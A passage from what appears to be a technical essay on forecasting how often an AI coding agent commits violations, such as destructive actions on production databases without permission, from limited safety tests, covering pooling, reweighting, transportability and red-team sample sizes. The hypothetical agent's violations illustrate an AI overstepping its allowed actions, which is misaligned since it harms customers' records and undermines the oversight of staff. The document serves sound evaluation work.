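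*μ*(1 − *μ*) / (*m* + 1)

With an average of 4%, a weight of 50 runs means that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, and a weight of 10 runs means about 5.9 points. Choosing between the two priors therefore means making a claim about how much the true rates differ between kinds of long task, which the evaluators can check.

The model has to separate real differences between kinds of task from luck. Suppose that the 200 long runs cover eight kinds of task, with 25 runs each. Even if every kind had a true rate of 4%, the eight observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. It would be about 4.8 points with a prior weight of 50, and about 7.0 with a weight of 10. Eight groups are too few to distinguish 3.9 from 4.8 reliably, but a spread of 7 or more would be a reason to prefer the lower weight. The evaluators can therefore estimate the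 weight from the data, but with eight violations in total they will still depend on judgement.

### When the two approaches agree

If the evaluators know the exact rate in the narrow class and nothing else bears on the case, their total evidence supports using that rate. In the formula, *n* becomes so large that *a* and *b* no longer matter, and the estimate becomes *k*/*n*. Devanesan agrees that a person who knows only the frequency in one class should use it for any member of that class.

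Suppose the evaluators knew the exact violation rate for long database tasks and also knew that this customer writes unusually vague instructions, but had no statistics on vague instructions. Under the narrowest-class rule, they would have to report the database rate, but Carnap's requirement would oblige them to adjust it if they had any reason to think that vagueness makes violations more likely.

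The approaches also differ when there is little data on the narrow class. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, describes this as a trade-off between narrowness and reliability. A model that describes a few cases with many features can memorise them and predict new ones badly, which statisticians call overfitting. For example, reporting a 0% violation rate from ten runs is a simple case of overfitting.

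Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes avoid the trade-off, since some fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. He limits the claim to large data sets with many features for each observation, so it offers little help with a suite that contains only eight violations on long tasks.

When there are no database runs, the two approaches give the same estimate, the 4% seen in the 200 other long runs, but with different uncertainty. Taken alone, those 200 runs give a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 7%. Partial pooling also allows for differences between kinds of task, which raises the upper limit to about 9% with a prior worth 50 runs and about 16% with a prior worth 10 runs.

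Unrepresentative data cause a different problem. Suppose the developer adds 500 clean runs on a toy database with a dozen records. Under the narrowest-class rule, the evaluators must either count these as database runs or leave them out. Under the total-evidence approach, they can treat the toy runs as a separate group that counts as far fewer than 500 real runs. If they instead put all 500 into the formula at full weight, with a prior equivalent to 50 runs, they get an estimate of 0.4%, which they can trust only to the extent that the toy database resembles real ones.

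### One prediction or many

Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish finding one individual's probability from making many predictions at once. Even unlimited data may not settle which reference class is right for a single individual, but with many predictions we can find out that at least one of two conflicting models is wrong.

The disagreements can be large in practice. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) cites a comparison of three validated scores for heart disease risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

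Suppose a model assigns a violation probability to every run of the coding agent. The model is consistent with a reference class if its average prediction for that class is within some tolerance *ε* of the observed rate. It is multicalibrated for a collection of classes if it is consistent with all of them, even when they overlap. The evaluators then don't have to choose between "long tasks" and "tasks from real customers", because the average prediction for each class has to be within *ε* of the observed rate.

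Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 and showed how to achieve it. They find a class where the average prediction is wrong and shift the predictions for its members. If the model predicts violations in 1% of long tasks and they occur in 4%, for example, its predictions for long tasks go up by three points. This may make the average wrong in another class, so they repeat the check. Each correction reduces the model's squared error, and since that error can't fall below zero, the process has to end.

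Chang and colleagues point out that many different models can be multicalibrated for the same classes. Roth and Tolbert resolve conflicts between such models with a method called Reconcile. It groups all the runs where one model's prediction exceeds the other's by more than *ε* into a new reference class. The models' average predictions for this class differ by more than *ε*, so the observed rate can't be within *ε*/2 of both. At least one model is wrong there, and correcting it makes it more accurate. Repeating this step produces two models that rarely disagree by much. In Roth and Tolbert's example, about 34,000 observations are enough to make two models agree within five percentage points on 95% of cases.

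A tolerance of five percentage points is too coarse for the coding agent. A model that predicted a 0% violation rate for every run would count as consistent with all four reference classes, since none has a rate above 3.8%. With a tolerance of half a point, the same formula gives about 20 million runs, even allowing for the smaller squared error of forecasts about rare events. This is a worst-case bound, and fewer runs might be enough, but no developer will get close to 20 million runs of long database tasks before release. A company that already has millions of logged runs is in a much better position.

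Multicalibration also can't supply evidence about situations that nobody has tested. In the two sets of tests from the end of the previous section, the rate was 2% on database tasks that evaluators wrote and 6% on real customers' other tasks. No run was a real customer's database task, so a model can predict anything for those tasks without changing its average in either class. The guarantee also applies only to runs from the same mix of situations as the data, so it may not hold if that mix changes after release.

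### Choosing the weights

Critics of the total-evidence approach most often complain that the answer depends on the prior. Its defenders usually reply that the prior matters less as data accumulate. That is true of the difference between estimates in percentage points, but the reply can mislead when a behaviour is rare, because the ratio between the estimates can grow. After ten clean runs, the prior worth 50 runs gives an estimate 1.7 times as high as the prior worth 10. After 200 clean runs, it is 4.2 times as high, and the ratio approaches five as clean runs accumulate. An evaluator who has seen no violations should therefore report estimates from several priors.

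Thousands of easy tests can also outweigh a few more relevant ones. A developer could centre the prior on the whole suite's violation rate of 0.34% and give it a weight of 10,000 runs. Two violations in ten database runs would then raise the estimate only to 0.36%, although the agent had failed a fifth of the most relevant tests. A multilevel model offers some protection, because the rates for chat and long tool tasks differ fortyfold, so the model gives results from one kind of task little weight when estimating the rate for another. But this depends on how the evaluators group the tasks. If they divided the chats into forty topics and the long tasks into three kinds, and the model treated all 43 groups alike, its average would mostly reflect chats.

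Correlated tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 200 long runs consist of 20 tasks with ten attempts each, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5. The standard correction divides 200 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, so these runs count as about 36 independent ones. The ten clean database runs might count as only two. In that case, they lower the estimate from 4% to only 3.8% with the stronger prior, or 3.3% with the weaker one.

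Using all the evidence still requires the judgement of relevance that was a problem for the narrowest-class rule, now in the choice of groups and weights. By centring the prior on 4%, the evaluators assume that a production database is just another kind of long task. An engineer who thinks violations are twice as likely there could centre it on 8%, and with a weight of 50 runs, the ten clean runs would give 6.7%. A colleague who remembers that the agent's training contained many warnings about production systems might choose 2% and get 1.7%. Both are using total evidence, and the formula gives no way to decide between them. Thirty more independent database runs might show who is right, because an agent with a rate of 8% would complete them all without a violation only 8% of the time, compared with 55% for an agent with a rate of 2%.

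## Stating what differs and correcting for it

The engineer who centred the prior on 8% and the colleague who chose 2% disagreed about what changes when the agent works on a production database. In the third approach, evaluators write down what differs between the tests and deployment, and what they assume stays the same, before they choose a reference class or weight any results.

For the coding agent, the list might include the mix of tasks, the wording of real users' requests, the size of the databases, and the permissions customers give the agent. The mix of tasks is the easiest to correct for.

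### Reweighting the tests

Suppose that, across all the developer's customers, half of deployment will be chat, 30% short tool tasks, 5% long tool tasks on production databases and 15% long tool tasks on other systems. If covariate shift is the only difference between testing and deployment, the evaluators just need to replace the test shares with these.

To do this, they weight each run by its task type's share of deployment divided by that type's share of the tests. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives the example of a reasoning benchmark with 60% algebra, 20% geometry and 20% combinatorics. If users ask about the three topics equally often, each algebra question gets a weight of 5/9 and each of the others gets 5/3. The coding agent's suite needs much larger corrections.

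| Kind of task | Share of tests | Share of deployment | Weight per run | Violation rate | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Short tool tasks | 18% | 30% | 1.7 | 1% | 0.30 |
| Long tool tasks, other systems | 2% | 15% | 7.5 | 4% | 0.60 |
| Long tasks, production database | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | 3.3% | 0.17 |

The first three groups contribute 0.95 percentage points. For the database tasks, the evaluators use the partially pooled estimate of 3.3% instead of the observed 0%, which brings the total to 1.1%. That is more than three times the raw suite's 0.34%, mainly because long tasks make up about 2% of the tests but 20% of deployment.

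Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few runs now count for a lot. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would be about as informative:

*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

Here *w* is the weight of a run, and the sums go over all runs. For the coding agent, the 10,010 runs are equivalent to about 2,250 equally weighted runs. By the same formula, the reweighted reasoning benchmark would keep 77% of its sample, compared with 23% for this suite. The ten database runs contribute more than half of the denominator. If the evaluators used observed frequencies throughout, one violation in those ten runs would raise the total by half a percentage point, compared with 0.006 points for one more violation in a chat.

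The formula is a rule of thumb that ignores differences in the violation rates, and here it overstates the precision of the weighted estimate. Violations are most common in the heavily weighted runs, so the results of those runs vary most by chance. If the four rates in the table were the true ones, the weighted estimate would be about as precise as one from 860 runs drawn at random from deployment.

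Truong and Koyejo mention that evaluators can cap extreme weights, which reduces variance but adds some bias. With a cap of 10, the effective sample size would double to about 4,500. But database tasks would then count as 1% of deployment instead of 5%, so the estimate would be more precise but would apply to a different set of customers.

### Situations with no tests

If the evaluators had run no database tasks, the weight for those tasks would be 5% divided by zero, and there would be no runs to apply it to. Software that rescales the remaining weights to add up to one would still produce a figure of 1.0% (0.95% divided by 0.95). That figure would be correct only if database tasks had the average rate of all the other tasks, which is a quarter of the rate for other long tasks. The effective sample size would rise to about 4,700, so the suite would look more informative after losing its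 most relevant tests.

Evaluators often can't sort deployment inputs into four groups. They can instead train a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs, and weight each test input by the classifier's odds that it came from deployment. The classifier needs examples of what users ask but not of how the new model responds, so logs from an earlier model might be enough. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, tried this with two kinds of classifier. In about 2% of cases, one of the classifiers gave a 100% probability that an input came from the target data, which made the weight infinite, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 99%. For an evaluator, such an input would be a warning that the test suite may contain nothing like it.

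A doubly robust estimator, which Truong and Koyejo also describe, starts from predicted rates and adds the weighted errors of those predictions on the tests. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the weights are correct, but ten runs are too few. If the evaluators predict a rate of 3.3% for database tasks, the observed rate in the ten clean runs is 3.3 points lower. The correction then removes the whole database contribution, and the total falls back to 0.95%.

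### Transportability

Reweighting is justified only if the rate for each kind of task stays the same, and test results alone can't establish that. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a formal way to state such assumptions and work out what follows from them. They study causal effects, such as the effect of a treatment on a disease. They call an effect transportable if researchers can compute it for a new population from experiments on the old one and observations of both.

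Researchers begin with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. They then add a marker pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. The result is called a selection diagram. Leaving a marker out is the stronger claim, because it means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both populations.

In their main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If only age has a marker, the formula is

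*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*)

The sum is over the age groups *z*, and the asterisk marks probabilities for New York. The expression do(*x*) means that the researchers assign the treatment instead of observing who chooses it. As an invented example, suppose 30% of younger patients and 10% of older ones recover after treatment. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are young and 40% in New York, the recovery rate is 24% in Los Angeles and 18% in New York.

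The calculation for the coding agent is the same, with kinds of task in place of age groups. As *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) explains, a transport formula specifies which information to take from the experiment and which from observations of the target population. For the agent, the rates come from the tests and the shares from deployment.

The same data can require different corrections. Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and that proficiency varies with age but has no effect on recovery. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, it may need correcting. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the recorded data can't distinguish these cases, so choosing the formula requires causal knowledge.

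Evaluators would face this problem if they grouped the agent's runs by the length of the user's prompt. Real prompts might be longer because customers paste in a company template, in which case no correction is needed. Or they might be longer because the tasks involve more of the customer's systems, and then the violation rate could well change.

Reweighting is harder when the treatment affects the variable used for grouping. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a drug changes a biological marker, which in turn affects a disease. Under their assumptions, the right weights are the marker's frequencies among treated people in the target population. Task length could pose a similar problem if evaluators measured it by the number of commands the agent runs. A new standing instruction might make the agent run more commands, so the evaluators would need task lengths under that instruction, which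 the old logs wouldn't contain.

Sometimes no formula exists. Suppose the evaluators had no database runs and thought that a production database might change how the agent decides whether to ask for permission. They would have to put a marker on the violation itself. Two agents could then behave identically in every test, while one never commits a violation on a production database and the other does so in half its tasks. Both agents would fit the diagram and the data, so no calculation from the test results could give the right rate for each. Pearl and Bareinboim say that when every variable has a marker, the experiment provides no information about the target.

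*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that returns a correct formula whenever one exists. If the procedure finds none, the evaluators need new data or a stronger assumption. They may be reluctant to write the assumption down. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", since a general warning about new settings sounds prudent and an explicit assumption invites criticism.

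### Conformal prediction under covariate shift

Unlike the corrections so far, which produce a rate, conformal prediction produces a range for a single outcome, such as the number of records the agent will change in a task. Evaluators predict this number for a set of held-out runs and find the margin of error that about 90% of the predictions fall within. A range extending that far on each side of the next prediction will contain the true number at least 90% of the time. This holds if the held-out runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them are random draws from the same mix.

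Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift by weighting each held-out error as described above. The range then contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time for cases drawn from the new mix, if outcomes depend on inputs in the same way as before, the weights are correct, and every kind of input in the new mix could also have appeared in the held-out data.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, across 5,000 random splits, with a target of 90% coverage. With no shift, the ordinary ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time. Changing the mix of test conditions lowered coverage to 82.2%, and applying the correct weights raised it to 90.8%. Weights estimated with classifiers gave 91.0%. These are good results, but the researchers created the shift by resampling, so the relation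 between inputs and outcomes could not change. Each input also had only five variables, whereas an agent's task may involve pages of text and thousands of files.

The method gives cautious ranges for rarely tested inputs because it treats the new case's own weight as an unlimited error. For a database task, that weight is 0.5% of the total in the agent's suite. A 90% range would be finite but a 99.9% range would be unlimited, which is reasonable for ten runs. For a chat, the weight is 0.006%, so even the 99.9% range would be finite.

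The guarantee is less useful for violations, because they are rare. Someone who predicted "no violation" for every run would be right about 99% of the time without knowing anything about the agent. The guarantee is also an average over the whole mix. The ranges could miss on every database task and still cover 90% of all tasks, as long as they were right for 95% of the others. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input unless its ranges have infinite expected length.

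*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the usual guarantee also requires the target mix to be fixed in advance, independently of the data. A developer could easily break this condition. If the sales staff see ten clean database runs and then promote the agent for database work, the test results have changed the deployment mix.

### Claims that pass through several steps

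The customer wants to know whether their records will be safe, which depends on more than the agent's behaviour in tests. The developer might argue that the model scores well on a benchmark, that a product built on the model will therefore perform well, that the customer's staff will catch most remaining mistakes, and that little harm will result. Each step concerns something different, and a different team may have studied each one.

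Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for each step of an inference is not by itself good evidence for the conclusion. Two steps connect only if the result of the first is the starting point of the second. Reynolds compares that result and starting point on five points: the system studied, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered. If they differ on any of these, the inference needs further evidence to bridge the difference.

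He gives an invented example from legal research. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. Lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for texts itself. Both results could be correct even if the product also overlooks a controlling case in 20% of requests. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers weren't checking for missing cases, so these omissions would go undetected and a fifth of the final memos would be defective.

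Vendors advertised commercial legal-research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. A study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Reynolds, found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had inferred the accuracy of the answers from how the products worked, without publishing any measurements of the answers.

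Steps can also fail to combine when they match on all five points. Let *B* be a system's benchmark result, *D* whether a draft contains a defect and *Z* the outcome after review. Then

*P*(*Z* | *B*) = Σ *P*(*Z* | *D*, *B*) *P*(*D* | *B*)

where the sum goes over the possible values of *D*. A study of reviewers usually measures *P*(*Z* | *D*), which ignores the system that wrote the draft. This is a safe substitute only if, among drafts with a defect and among drafts without one, the benchmark result provides no further information about the outcome of review. Reynolds gives a case where it does. Reviewers catch 90% of defects on average, but high-scoring systems mostly leave out authorities, which is hard to notice, while low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which is easy. The average then overstates how much review helps with the best systems.

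The same thing could happen with the coding agent. Suppose staff must approve each of its commands, and a study of short tasks finds that they catch 90% of violations. Applying that catch rate to the 1.1% forecast leaves 0.11%. But over two-thirds of the forecast violations occur in long tasks, where staff may get tired and approve commands without reading them. If staff caught only half of the violations in long tasks, the remaining rate would be 0.42%, almost four times as high.

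### A worked audit

Reynolds then works through a longer invented case, in which an Ontario employment-law group wants to use a research assistant for two kinds of request, those about whether a termination clause is enforceable and those about how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The firm selects 200 past files of each kind. Before anyone sees the assistant's drafts, two lawyers list the authorities each memo must cite. The assistant writes every memo twice, once normally and once with similar but irrelevant cases added to its search results. Scorers count the defective memos before and after a lawyer's review.

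The firm sets its rule in advance. A use is supported if the one-sided 95% upper limit on the final defect rate is below 3% and no untraceable citation survives review. It is defeated if the corresponding lower limit is above 3% or an untraceable citation survives review. Otherwise, the use is unresolved.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
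| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |

With normal search results, review reduced the number of defective termination memos by 97% but defective notice memos by only 65%. A firm that measured review on termination requests and assumed it would work equally well on notice requests would have seriously overestimated its effect, even though both are employment-law research for the same lawyers.

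The study also provides no evidence that the developer's benchmark predicts defects. The firm tested only one system, so the benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests and can't explain why some went wrong. Reynolds says the local study replaces the inference from the benchmark. The firm can approve the assistant for termination clauses without deciding whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning.

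This kind of audit builds on educational testing. In Michael Kane's argument-based approach, as Reynolds describes it, validity is a property of a proposed interpretation and use of test scores, not of the test itself. Whoever proposes the use must state and support each inference and assumption, with more evidence for more ambitious claims. Kane writes that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds agrees but adds that someone must first check whether the links connect. He grants that Kane's approach already allows such checks, so his contribution is a procedure for making them.

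Salaudeen and colleagues applied similar ideas to AI in 2025. Their framework connects measurements to the claims people base on them, and they recognise that the people who produce a measurement may not be the people who rely on it. Reynolds agrees with this approach but thinks it leaves open whether one study's conclusion provides the premise for the next. For the coding agent, the framework would help the evaluators decide what evidence supports the 4% rate and what would support a claim about human review. Reynolds's audit would then show that the review study covered only short tasks.

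Evidence about the last step, harm in use, has its own problems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines reports that US regulators collect on automated vehicles. Crash reports help regulators notice problems, but a company whose cars drive more miles will have more crashes to report even if its cars are equally safe. A study of Waymo's vehicles accounted for this by calculating crash rates over 7.14 million miles driven without a human driver. Comparing those rates with human drivers' rates still requires matching the roads and conditions. A developer with three reported database losses would likewise need to know how many database tasks its customers had run, and whether they report every loss.

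### What an average can hide

Even a correct result may lack the detail that the next step requires. Reynolds shows this with three invented scenarios, each with 100 test items scored under two conditions. In the first, no item's score changes. In the second, half the items improve by 0.20 and half get worse by 0.20. In the third, no score changes, but ten items have a high expected loss of 0.80 under both conditions. The average change is zero in all three, so someone who receives only that average can't tell a stable system from an erratic one, or from one that reliably fails on the same ten items.

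Reynolds also reports data from Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median net change in score was 0.7 percentage points, while the median of the average absolute change per question was 6.8 points. He warns that the 32 results aren't independent, because the combinations share questions and related models. But they still show that large changes in both directions can cancel out in real evaluations.

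For the coding agent, there could be a similar problem with the 4% rate on long tasks. If 20 of the 200 runs involved deleting records and all eight violations occurred in those 20, the rate would be 40% for those runs and 0% for the rest. A customer with a database would want to know this, but could find out only if the developer kept the results of individual runs. Reynolds accepts that such data may be confidential, and suggests giving independent auditors secure access to it.

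### Unknown differences

The main objection to this approach is that evaluators may not know which differences matter. They can correct for the mix of tasks because they thought of it, but a difference nobody listed may have a larger effect. Reynolds admits that an audit doesn't guarantee that anyone has anticipated every important difference. Pearl and Bareinboim likewise acknowledge that drawing a selection diagram takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram. If evaluators were unsure and marked every variable as possibly different, they couldn't predict anything.

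The other two approaches also depend on assumptions about how databases differ from other systems, and writing the assumptions down at least lets others challenge them. The evaluators can also check how much an unlisted difference would matter. If it doubled the violation rate on all long tasks, including database tasks, the forecast would rise from 1.1% to 1.9%. If the developer would release the agent at either figure, it doesn't need to find out first whether the difference has that effect.

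A completed list can still create false confidence. Reynolds points out that someone can fill in every field of an audit while relying on poor evidence, or keep narrowing a claim until it passes. Declaring the claim before seeing the results makes such narrowing harder, but not impossible.

### The cost of an audit

Another objection is that all this may take more work than testing the agent where the customer will use it. Correcting for even one difference can require many runs. If the word "production" in a prompt halves the violation rate from 4% to 2%, evaluators would need about 1,100 independent runs with the word and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By contrast, 78 database runs without a violation would be enough to push the upper limit on the violation rate below 3.8%.

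Direct tests also improve the forecast for the whole deployment mix. Another 100 database runs would raise the effective sample size from 2,250 to about 4,600, while another 100,000 chats would raise it only to about 2,400. So where evaluators can test the target case safely and cheaply, they should usually do that before building an elaborate correction. Reynolds largely agrees. He says that direct local evidence is often preferable to an inference from a benchmark, and that a modest review of past files and a trial period could be enough for a small firm that approves only a narrow use.

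But direct testing isn't always possible. The developer can't test every customer's systems before release, and a violation during a test on a production database could destroy real records. Reynolds notes that letting a high-stakes system cause harm in order to learn whether it is safe only moves the consequences of the uncertainty elsewhere. Evaluators could instead run the agent on a restored copy of the customer's database. They would still have to consider how the copy differs from the live system, such as whether other people are changing the records at the same time, but they would have far fewer differences to consider than they started with.

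## How gaps in the test suite change the choice

Even with a restored copy of the customer's database, evaluators can run only so many tests, and customers will use the agent in ways the evaluators never tried. How well each rule works depends on what the suite is missing. It may contain few or no tests of some kinds of task. Evaluators may have picked tests because they were difficult or because they were easy to run. Users may also do things with the agent that nobody thought to list.

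### Few tests

With ten database runs and 200 long runs on other systems, the evaluators can estimate the database rate from the ten runs alone or use the rate from the 200. Ten runs can only give estimates of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. If the true rate is 4%, the estimate will be 0% about two-thirds of the time and 10% or more otherwise, so it is right on average but always at least 4 percentage points off. The 200 runs give a much steadier estimate, but for a different kind of task.

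Let *p* be the true violation rate on databases and *q* the true rate on other long tasks, with *n* and *m* runs respectively. The expected squared errors are

Database runs only: *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

Borrowed rate: (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*m*

If both rates are near 4%, using the database runs alone gives an expected squared error of 0.0384/10, or 0.00384, a typical error of 6.2 percentage points. Sampling error in the borrowed rate contributes only 0.0384/200, or 0.00019. Borrowing therefore gives a lower expected squared error if (*p* − *q*)² is below about 0.00365, meaning the two rates differ by less than about 6 percentage points. This break-even difference shrinks as database runs accumulate.

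| Database runs | Difference between the rates at which borrowing stops winning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 points |
| 50 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 0 points |

The table simplifies by using 4% for both sampling errors. If the rate on other long tasks is exactly 4% and the database rate varies, borrowing does better whenever the database rate is between about 1% and 15%. Below 1%, the ten database runs do better only because they almost always give 0%, which is then close to the truth. An evaluator who wrote down 0% without running any tests would do better still.

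The evaluators don't know how far apart the two rates are, and ten clean runs do little to narrow the range, so they need a view on how much databases matter. In the partial pooling described earlier, a prior worth 50 runs amounts to expecting a difference of about 2.7 points, which makes borrowing clearly better. A prior worth ten runs amounts to expecting about 5.9 points, almost exactly the break-even difference. At the break-even difference, a simple average of the two estimates has half the expected squared error of either one, so partial pooling is better than using either one alone if its weight is roughly right.

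### Choosing a class by model selection

Lawyers face the same trade-off. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers want to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, because that group's background risk is low. The defendant's lawyers point out that she smokes or takes hormone supplements. A class defined by everything known about her would contain only her. A jury could reject an absurd class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but the lawyers will propose only plausible ones.

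Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the problem statisticians call model selection, which includes deciding how complicated a curve to fit to a set of points. A class that is too narrow is like an overfitted curve, and one that is too broad misses real differences. Statisticians have criteria that reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for complexity, and Cheng proposes that courts use them to decide which side's class is better.

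The evaluators can apply a common criterion, the Akaike information criterion, to the coding agent. A model's score is 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of rates the model estimates and *L* is the probability of the observed results given those rates. Lower scores are better. A single rate for all 210 long runs scores 70.0, while separate rates for databases and other systems score 71.2, so the evaluators should use the single rate and report 3.8%. Separating long tool tasks from short ones, however, lowers the score by about six points.

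The criterion would favour a separate database rate after 27 clean database runs, whereas Kyburg's comparison of intervals would need about 60. But selecting one class instead of averaging can change the estimate abruptly, here from 3.5% after 26 clean runs to 0% after 27. The criterion is also an approximation for large samples, so it is only a rough guide for ten runs.

Cheng accepts that nobody knows how to find the single best model, but he thinks a court can manage without it because it only has to choose between the classes that the two sides propose. A developer testing its own agent has no opponent with a reason to propose an unfavourable class. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replied to Cheng with methods for selecting the features that matter to a prediction. His example is predicting whether Richard Nixon was a pacifist,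 given that he was both a Quaker and a Republican, and that most Quakers are pacifists but most Republicans aren't. Feature selection doesn't need an opponent, but it needs enough data to show which features matter, and the long tool tasks contain only eight violations.

### How much a given number of tests can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three conditions for inferring deployment behaviour from tests by a red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave. Statistical sufficiency means having enough tests to distinguish a real difference from chance. Distributional validity means the test inputs represent deployment inputs. Structural generalisation means the model passes because it reliably avoids the harm, so it would still pass if someone reworded the prompts. A suite with too few tests fails the first condition, and the other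 gaps in this section mainly concern the second.

Kaur calculates how many tests are enough by comparing the hypothesis that the failure rate is *p* with the hypothesis that it is half of *p*. The table gives the number of independent prompts that would support each claim if none of them produced a failure.

| Claim after a clean result | If *p* is 1% | If *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 |
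| A model with rate *p* would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 |

Kaur works out how far the odds must change from how bad each error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds have to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts when the rate in question is 1%.

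Comparing two models is harder. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, the evaluator would detect it only 23% of the time. With the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined, which has 2,100 questions, the evaluator would detect it 59% of the time. Kaur assumed these failure rates, and two of the suites don't measure harmful behaviour directly, so the calculation doesn't rank the suites by quality.

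Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a suspected failure rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. Both results then point towards the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts. If the suspected rate is 0.1%, a single failure counts against the model and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

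What counts as one test also matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them is the rate per response, which can't be calculated from the card.

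### No tests

Suppose the evaluators had never run the ten database tasks. Both rules would then give 4%, as before, but partial pooling would give a wider range. A customer who received only the narrowest-class figure couldn't tell that nobody had tested a database. The width of the pooled range would come entirely from the prior, because the evaluators would have no database results to check it against.

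They could instead calculate a range for the overall violation rate without assuming anything about the rate on database tasks. In the deployment mix from the previous section, the other three kinds of task contribute 0.95 percentage points to the overall rate, and database tasks make up 5% of use. The database rate must be between 0% and 100%, so the overall rate must be between 0.95% and 5.95%. Each further assumption or result narrows this range.

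| What the evaluators assume or know about databases | Overall violation rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95% to 5.95% |
| Violations occur in at most half of tasks | 0.95% to 3.45% |
| Ten independent clean runs (95% confidence) | 0.95% to 2.2% |
| The rate is between one and two times that of other long tasks | 1.15% to 1.35% |
| The rate is the same as for other long tasks | 1.15% |

The ranges ignore sampling error in the other three rates, but they show how much of the precision in 1.15% comes from an assumption. They also show that a small test can be useful. Ten clean runs were little help in deciding whether the database rate was 0.34% or 3.8%, but they lower the upper end of this range from 5.95% to 2.2%.

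These bounds are much less useful to the customer with the database. All of that customer's tasks fall in the untested group, so without an assumption the range is 0% to 100%. If the evaluators assume that databases are one to two times as risky as other systems, the range narrows to 4% to 8%, and the customer can ask them to justify that assumption.

The overall range is fairly narrow only because the evaluators know that database tasks are 5% of use. Without that knowledge, even a perfect test result sets no limit on the deployment rate. Kaur proves this with a hypothetical harm that occurs only in situations that are extremely rare in the tests but make up almost all of deployment. The model could then pass every test and still cause harm nearly every time someone used it.

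Safety precautions can leave a group untested. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company wrote that it had temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access, after incidents of its own. The pause is reasonable, but it removes evidence about a setting in which many customers use these models. The coding agent's evaluators have the same problem with live databases.

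### Tests chosen for difficulty or convenience

A large group of tests can still mislead if the evaluators chose them partly by how the model was likely to behave. Let *s* be how many times more likely a task is to enter the suite if the agent would commit a violation on it than if it wouldn't. Then

odds of a violation in the tests = *s* × odds of a violation in use

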